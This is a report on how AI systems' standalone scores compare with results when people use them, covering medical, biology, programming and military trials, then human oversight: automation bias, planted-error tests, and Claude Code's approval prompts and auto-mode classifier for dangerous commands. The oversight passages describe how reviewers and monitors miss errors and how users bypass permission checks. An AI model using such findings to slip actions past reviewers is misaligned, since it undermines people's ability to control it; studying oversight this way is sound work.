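In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a very wide gap between language models' own scores and the results of people using them. Doctors wrote 10 medical scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. The researchers tested three models alone on the scenarios, then recruited 1,298 people in Britain, according to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to The New Indian Express' *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds*. Some participants used one of these models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a web search.

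| | Models alone | People using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. A tester who looked only at the models' stand-alone score of 94.9 percent for naming the illness would have expected them to help a great deal. The stand-alone score for choosing the right action, such as calling an ambulance, was a better warning. That choice matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and the models got it wrong in over 40 percent of cases even when given the whole scenario.

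According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), communication broke down in both directions. Participants often didn't know what information the model needed, and its replies mixed good recommendations with poor ones. The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. In one, a participant given a scenario of bleeding on the brain mentioned a stiff neck, sensitivity to light and the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. Another described the same symptoms but called the headache "terrible", and the model advised lying down in a dark room. The second participant hardly made a mistake, so informing users better would not have prevented that failure.

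The participants were acting out made-up cases. Ethan Goh, a Stanford researcher quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, said they might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in real pain might report more symptoms, or be too frightened to describe them clearly.

### How closely simulated patients match real ones

Testers who can't afford 1,298 participants may use simulated users instead, but the Oxford trial gives some reason to doubt that substitute. The New Indian Express reports that, unlike the simulated patients testers often use, real participants frequently left out relevant facts. They also misread the options the chatbot offered, or ignored its advice.

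A model that plays a patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and can report every symptom in one clear paragraph. A test with such patients will then come out closer to the stand-alone score than to the result with people. Testers can correct for this only if they know what real people leave out. In the grants office, the tester instructs her simulated applicant to mention his lodger only if the chatbot asks, but she made up this behavior. If transcripts showed that 40 percent of real applicants with lodgers forget to mention them, she could give the same instruction to 40 percent of her simulated applicants with lodgers.

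This would still leave out the applicants who receive correct advice and don't follow it. The 40 percent figure would also apply only to the chatbot that produced the transcripts, since another might prompt people for the missing facts. Testers would therefore need to repeat the comparison with real people periodically, though with far fewer people than a full trial would need.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

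AI developers and governments worry that language models could help untrained people acquire dangerous biological skills. The models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, gave them all four hours' training in using language models, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered the trial in advance,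 and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The main result, in the first row, shows no benefit from the models, but so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate one. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent.

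Participants with the models did modestly better on other measures. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned one. Together, the results make a very large benefit from the mid-2025 models unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

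The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, because a language model cannot do physical laboratory work. The gap is therefore between written tests and laboratory work. Some of this gap probably comes from the task itself, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and a video can show what healthy cells look like.

### Experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied people at the other end of the range of skill. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor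 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They measured

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted an S of −24 percent, and economists and machine-learning experts predicted −39 and −38 percent. The result was +19 percent, so the tasks took longer with AI. Afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent.

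METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a later test of one of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone on 18 tasks from two of the same projects. Its code passed the projects' automated tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to use. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, mainly because the model had written too few tests, documented the code badly or ignored the project's formatting rules. The sample was small, and the people who estimated the repair times had not written the original code.

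Much of this gap existed before any programmer worked with the code, because the automated score left out things that the projects require. A stricter test of the system alone could have found that part of the gap. In the medical trial, by contrast, the models lost most of their advantage in conversation with people.

METR (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Four maintainers of three well-known software projects reviewed AI-written solutions to problems from their own projects, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. According to The Decoder, they would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. Some rejections were about style, but in many cases the code didn't fix the problem.

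METR also tried to repeat the trial with programmers. METR (2026) reports on 57 participants, 10 from the first trial and 47 new, who worked on more than 800 tasks starting in August 2025.

| | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

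METR calls these later figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those who did take part held back tasks for the same reason. For example, if AI cuts a programmer's time by 10 percent on half of her tasks and by 60 percent on the other half, and all the tasks take equally long without it, the true saving is 35 percent. But if she submits only the tasks where AI saves 10 percent, the trial will measure 10 percent. METR thinks AI probably now speeds these programmers up by more than its data show.

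Asking people is easier, but the first trial showed that their estimates can be very wrong. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents typically reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave lower estimates of the change in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

### US Air Force planning exercises

Military results from 2025 look much more favourable to AI, but the measurement behind them is weaker. In an exercise called DASH-2, military crews matched weapons to targets with and without software that proposed options. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that led the exercise, said the software took about 8 seconds to produce 10 options, while crews took 16 minutes to produce three (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, The War Zone).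 He added that not all of the software's options were workable. For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor when the target was under cloud.

Someone therefore has to check the options, and the 8 seconds don't include the time this takes. If a crew checks all 10, the software saves time only if each check takes less than about 95 seconds. The US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) says that two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a crew could check. The department described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

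The US Air Force reported that in DASH-3, a later exercise, 97 percent of the best software's options were viable. People took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and 48 percent of those were viable. This comparison favors the software because it compares the best program with typical human performance. An officer said his team had seen no hallucinations, but Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

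The Air Force ran these exercises and measured the results itself. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* lists the service's research laboratory among the organisers, which may have improved the measurement but doesn't make it independent. The headline figures also describe software alone or people alone, so they can't show whether a crew with the software made better decisions than the software alone would have.

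### Averages across hundreds of experiments

A single trial may be unusual, so researchers also combine many. To put different outcomes on one scale, they often use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size:

g ≈ [(M₁ − M₂) / s] · [1 − 3/(4d − 1)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, s is the pooled standard deviation and d is the total number of participants minus two. If results follow a normal distribution, a g of 0.5 means that the average member of the first group does better than about 69 percent of the second group.

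*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The same team has since built a program that uses AI agents to find and analyse new studies. Its latest run, reported in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), drew on 420 papers, all about generative AI.

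| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real. The same pattern appeared with the better grants system, where the screener did better with the system than she would have done alone, but worse than the system alone.

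Part of the negative figure could be an artefact, because the better of two measured averages tends to be too high by chance. If people and AI perform equally well and each average has a standard error of s/√n, the higher average will exceed the true value by about 0.56·s/√n on average. With 30 measurements on each side, this makes a combination that performs just as well as either alone look worse by about 0.10. The bias shrinks as samples grow or as the real difference between people and AI widens, so it probably explains only a minor part of −0.35.

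The 2026 analysis has other weaknesses. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons, or 9 percent, included a test of the AI alone. Results varied greatly between studies. The team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work in English, and they found signs that small studies may have inflated the benefit to people.

In the 2026 analysis, a system's score when tested alone partly predicted how much it helped people. AI helped people most in experiments where the AI alone did better than people alone. A tester who knows both scores can therefore guess whether a system is likely to help, but an average across experiments doesn't show how much it would help in a particular office.

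### Cases in which people with AI beat both

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One explanation is that people who are better at the task can also tell when the AI is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that combinations also tended to gain when people were creating something and lose when they were making decisions, and that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

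The gain of 0.46 has not been clearly replicated. In the 2026 analysis, when people alone did better than AI alone, people with AI did not outperform people alone by a wide margin. In those experiments, a comparison with people alone is also a comparison with the better of the two.

The evidence is firmer for combining judgements that people and AI have made separately. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025) describes statistically combining independent judgements as having well-documented gains over either people or AI alone. This fits the earlier grants example, in which a second opinion was most useful when the screener and the system got different files wrong. Dividing the work may also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, compared with both people alone and the better of people or AI alone, when people and AI handled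 different parts of a task.

Feedback from experts can also improve what an AI system produces. Yi and colleagues at the freelance marketplace Upwork gave AI agents 322 fairly simple jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. When an agent failed, an expert told it which criteria it had missed and it tried again.

| Model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
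| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, and the experts' comments followed the same criteria that decided the final score. The freelancers who first did the jobs had satisfied their clients every time, so there is no evidence here that an expert working with an agent does better than an expert alone. But the model that scored highest on its own stayed well ahead after feedback. The other two changed places, by a margin too small to be meaningful.

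### What causes the gap

For a model's knowledge to help in a conversation, the person must first give it enough information and then recognise and use the right part of its reply. In the medical trial, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time with full information, while people using them did so at most 34.5 percent of the time. If nobody found the answer by other means, only about 36 percent of the correct answers remained after both steps. Losing 40 percent at each step would produce that result, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The even split is an illustration, though CNA reports that user error seemed to account for about half of the mistakes.

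People may also be right to ignore a system. The programmers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said that they had to make major changes to its code. They knew their projects well, so rejecting bad suggestions protected quality but used up time. Rejection can also come too early. In a test several years ago by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone. (Experiments with deliberately wrong advice are a better way to measure how often people accept what they should reject.)

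How well a benchmark score predicts results with people depends on the kind of task, because benchmarks often leave out the hardest part. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI did worse on large, old projects with many unwritten conventions, and that it slowed programmers more on tasks they knew well. In the biology trial, language models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals, and beginners couldn't easily tell which answers were wrong.

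Skill with the tool is a popular explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, though heavy use isn't the same as skilled use. Of those with access, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Becker and colleagues found that programmers with previous experience of Cursor slowed down about as much as the others, and they saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever* offers another possible explanation, that people in these experiments seldom find out whether their decisions were right, so they have little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

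### How far results from older models apply now

The medical, biology and first programming trials all used models released by August 2025. OpenAI told CNA that it had phased out the model used in the medical trial and that its current models were far less likely to make common mistakes, citing internal data.

These results go out of date. Among programmers who took part in both METR trials, the best estimate changed from a slowdown to a speed-up of similar size within about a year, though the second figure is unreliable. A developer who still cites the 19 percent slowdown as a fact about current tools is misusing the trial. The biology result is a poor guide to present risk for the same reason, and Hong and colleagues themselves advise against using it as a worst-case estimate.

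Better medical knowledge could have helped people in the Oxford trial only a little, because the models already identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of scenarios when given all the details. A newer model could still help people much more if it asked about missing symptoms or gave one clear recommendation, but a test that supplies the whole scenario wouldn't measure that improvement.

The pattern in the averages held for both older and generative AI, even as individual figures changed. If AI systems continue to overtake people at more tasks, it suggests that they will help people more, but that people will more often make the result worse than the system could achieve alone. This extrapolates from averages, and new ways of dividing the work could prove it wrong.

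### A trial that would settle the question

None of these trials measured everything needed on the same tasks. The Oxford trial came closest because it tested three models alone, participants using those models, and a control group. A stronger trial would use current models, register its analysis in advance, and add two inexpensive conditions to separate the causes of the gap.

| Condition | Purpose |
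|---|---|
| People with their usual tools | Shows whether the system helps |
| System alone, with complete information | Gives the ordinary stand-alone score |
| System alone, with only what real users told it | Measures the cost of what people leave out |
| People with the system | Gives the joint result |
| Simulated users with the system | Shows how closely they match real people |

Suppose the second, third and fourth conditions score 95, 60 and 35 percent. Then what people leave out lowers the score by 35 points, and what they do with the replies lowers it by another 25. Testers could also send the same users' opening messages to each new model on the day of its release. This would show whether the model asks for the missing facts, but only a new trial could show how people would respond to its questions.

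The trial would need about 320 people in each of its two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate in the biology trial. That is more than four times as many people as took part in the biology trial. Researchers would need fewer people if they used an easier task or measured partial progress.

Such a trial would also need to compare several systems. With three, ranking them by stand-alone score would give the same order as ranking them by their results with people one time in six by chance. With five, this would happen one time in 120.

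The group without AI may become the hardest to fill. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and a return to fixed tasks that programmers can't choose or withhold. Fixed tasks would also let researchers run the AI alone on the same work, but they would lose some of the realism that made METR's first trial valuable.

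## Whether people catch the system's errors

Most people in the Oxford medical trial failed to get the right answer from models that could have given it. Overseeing a system takes a different skill, the ability to notice wrong output and reject it. The most direct way to measure this skill is to plant known errors and count how many of them people catch.

The share of errors that people catch varies widely between studies. In a test described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, doctors checked 200 radiology reports for planted mistakes, such as confusing left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of them and less senior doctors 80 percent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers in a coding study caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. The doctors were looking for errors and had many to find, whereas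 the testers were trying to finish a coding task and each saw one dangerous command.

### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

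| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70 percent of each group consulted it.

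The trial was small and used fictitious patients. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors would do better with no advice than with advice that is sometimes wrong.

An earlier experiment with mammograms found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

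| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions includes both the benefit of the correct ones and the harm of the wrong ones.

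To isolate the harm, researchers need to know how people do without any advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* makes this comparison for the much simpler task of classifying images of dark and light cells. On the images for which a simulated AI system gave wrong recommendations, people working alone made errors 4 percent of the time, while people with the system made errors 35 percent of the time. Nearly all of them could see the right answer, but many followed the system anyway. The standard deviation between participants was 39 points, which suggests that some followed the wrong advice nearly every time and others hardly ever did.

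Some groups are harder to mislead. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists judging images in their own field relied little on AI advice, but more when it was correct.

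Participants in the nurses' pilot also reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations, but they often accepted them anyway. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians got 62.5 percent of diagnoses right when an AI tool was correct and 40 percent when it was wrong, but their confidence did not follow the tool's accuracy. Asking overseers how much they trust a system or how sure they are is therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors they miss.

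### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer. Under its original default settings, it asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users approved 97 percent of these requests and concluded that many were probably doing so by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't prove that users miss bad requests, meaning those a careful user would refuse. Let q be the share of requests that are bad. Users refused 3 percent of all requests, so even if every refusal was right, they wrongly approved at least q − 0.03 of all requests. If q is 0.10, they missed at least 70 percent of the bad requests. But if q is 0.03 or less, they may have caught every bad request, or none if they refused only harmless ones. Anthropic thinks most requests are probably safe and routine, so q is likely to be small, and when q is small the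 approval rate is almost no help in estimating how many bad requests users missed.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly willing to refuse. But this doesn't show that they check for danger better when reviewing plans than when making other decisions, because they may reject a harmless plan that isn't what they wanted.

Users also require fewer approvals as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder. For users with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, *Measuring agent autonomy*. The summary also reports that the rate at which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about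 9 percent.

Experienced users may be watching the system and stepping in when needed instead of approving each step, which could be a sensible use of their attention. They may also have become complacent, or have changed default settings that never suited them, as Anthropic acknowledges. An interruption doesn't prove that a user caught an error, since she might have thought of a better idea, and an approval doesn't prove that she missed one.

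To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers refused it 143 times. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its "auto mode", in which a classifier model sorts commands into safe and risky and does the approving.

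| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89 percent, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised this only to 89.6 percent. The testers refused 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked but 5 percent of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the classifier failed. Sceptics of human oversight worry about this overlap between human and machine errors.

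Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline. Alternatively, the testers who got through that many requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest and read least from the beginning.

The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so programmers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100 percent, so the 89 percent is hard to judge without the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't include.

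Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may be doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

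### Why rare errors are hard to catch

When a reviewer flags an item as wrong, the flag is a hit if the item is wrong and a false alarm if it is correct. Her hit rate is one minus her miss rate. Suppose she reviews 10,000 items, 10 of which are wrong, with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. The less senior doctors in the radiology test also had a hit rate of 80 percent.

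Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 items, 10 of which contain errors. She catches 8 of the errors but also flags 2 percent of the 9,990 correct items, which is about 200. Only 8 of her roughly 208 alarms, or one in 26, are real. At 30 seconds an item, the review takes about 83 hours, more than 10 hours for each error caught.

After a few dozen false alarms, most people would become slower to flag another item. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse such judgements, this means the reviewer has raised her threshold, the level of suspicion at which she flags an item. A higher threshold reduces both false alarms and hits. If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for correct and wrong items, a reviewer with the rates above faces the following choices.

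| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Errors caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 9.5 | 999 | 0.9% |
| Middle | 2% | 8 | 200 | 3.8% |
| High | 0.1% | 4.2 | 10 | 30% |

With the high threshold, nearly a third of her alarms are real, so she looks much more competent to her colleagues, but she misses more than half of the errors.

Raising the threshold can even be rational. Let p be the share of items that are wrong. Let L be how many times likelier a wrong item is than a correct one to look exactly as suspicious as an item at her threshold. The odds that such an item is wrong are then L·p/(1−p). Flagging it is worthwhile if those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a needless check. This gives the condition

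cost of a miss / cost of a needless check > (1−p) / (p·L)

At the middle threshold, L is about 5.8. If one item in 10 is wrong, flagging is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a needless check. If one in 1,000 is wrong, a miss has to cost more than about 170 times as much. A reviewer who keeps her old threshold after the system improves may be wasting her employer's money on needless checks, unless the remaining errors are very costly.

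Real alarms are also less likely to be right when errors are rarer. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* found errors in 117 of 800 consecutive reports (14.6 percent), and 56.5 percent of the model's alarms were right. If only one report in 1,000 contained an error, and the model's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be right.

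Reviewers can be very good at catching errors when they already know the right answer and errors are common. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians can often remember what they said, but they find omissions harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

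### Whether unaided detection gets worse

Reviewers may also get worse at finding problems on their own if a system usually finds them first. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

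| | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They also point out that a trial comparing only the last two rows would show a gain of about 3 points from AI, even though both rates were lower than before AI was introduced.

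The rate was lower even with AI, so the decline may have another cause. The clinics did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors or different patients might lower the detection rate with or without AI. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, but they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. Doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

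Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. In this Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then found polyps in 36.3 percent after they stopped using it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

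Both results could be true. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors may pay less attention while AI is part of their routine and recover once it is gone, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. In that case, the decline would come more from inattention than from lost skill. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a decline limited to polyps under 5 millimetres, which it didn't count, and three of its inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

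A hospital whose AI fails for a day is in the situation the Polish study examined, so the Norwegian result is only limited reassurance. Neither study measured a true miss rate, because nobody knew how many growths each patient had.

### Remedies and their costs

People are less likely to be swayed by a system's bad advice if they judge the case themselves before seeing its answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers judged classroom scenarios. Their judgements may not be more accurate, though, because someone who rejects bad advice can still choose another wrong answer.

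A person who judges each file before seeing the system's mark has to do the whole job. If a screener in the grants office needs 12 minutes for a file by herself and 5 with the system's mark, this method adds 7 minutes per file. The office could reserve it for hard files and a random sample of the others.

Prompts that force reflection take less time. The office might make the screener type in the income from the payslip before she can accept a mark. At 20 seconds a file, this would add about five and a half hours per 1,000 files. Budzyń and colleagues suggest research on "cognitive forcing techniques" of this sort, but they don't show that the techniques work.

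A general warning takes even less effort, but does less to help people catch errors. In the experiment with dark and light cells, telling people that the AI could be wrong lowered their error rate on images for which it gave wrong advice only from 35 to 32 percent. The warning helped more in a second phase, in which the error rate was 15 percent for people who had been warned, 24 percent for those who had not, and 6 percent for those who had never had the system's help.

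Any prompt that interrupts people gives them a reason to turn it off. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Showing people how uncertain an answer is could direct their attention to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 doctors and six cases, three of which had deliberate errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the doctors saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. The researchers based the ratings and traffic lights on the average of three other kinds of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

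This is the best direct evidence for any of these remedies, but the true benefit could be very small. The trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light requires running three more models on every case. It may also work less well outside the experiment, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so other models had a good chance of disagreeing with those errors. When several models make the same mistake on their own, the light will be green even though they are wrong.

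The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people catch a system's errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* criticises earlier studies for concentrating on whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglecting how its explanation influenced the doctor.

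An explanation is more likely to help screeners catch errors if it gives them something to check. They can compare "Rejected because the June payslip shows £2,900" with a particular line of the payslip. "Rejected after a full assessment of household circumstances" sounds thorough but gives them nothing specific to check. Both explanations take time to read, and checking the first takes longer.

Another option is to give people fewer items to review. In the earlier case, suppose an automatic filter catches 9 of the 10 errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the correct items. The reviewer now has about 509 items to check instead of 10,000. At her old hit and false-alarm rates, she catches 7 errors and raises only 10 false alarms. But nobody reviews the error the filter missed. Auto mode in Claude Code works partly this way, since the agent sometimes asks the user for permission after the classifier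 blocks a command.

### Seeded errors in daily work

Airport baggage screening uses seeded errors in ordinary work as well as in tests. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Screeners get practice at finding weapons, which they might otherwise never see, and their employers get a running estimate of the share they catch.

The reviewer's employer could do the same by adding 90 planted errors to the 10 real ones in her 10,000 items. She would then catch 80 errors in all, and 29 percent of her alarms would be real or planted errors instead of 4 percent, which gives her more reason to keep her threshold for raising an alarm low. A hit rate of 80 percent on the 90 planted errors would also have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large decline.

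If the reviewer misses a planted error, the employer has to remove it before it reaches a customer. The employer must also make planted errors resemble the system's own, which is harder than planting guns in airport baggage scans. Guns look much the same in any bag, but an AI system's errors can change with every update, so even its real past errors go out of date as test material.

Telling people what they missed may not be enough to correct their reliance on the system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. It is uncertain whether regularly planting errors would overcome this. Each tester in Anthropic's experiment saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether seeing earlier ones would have kept testers alert.

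### Measuring misses in ordinary work

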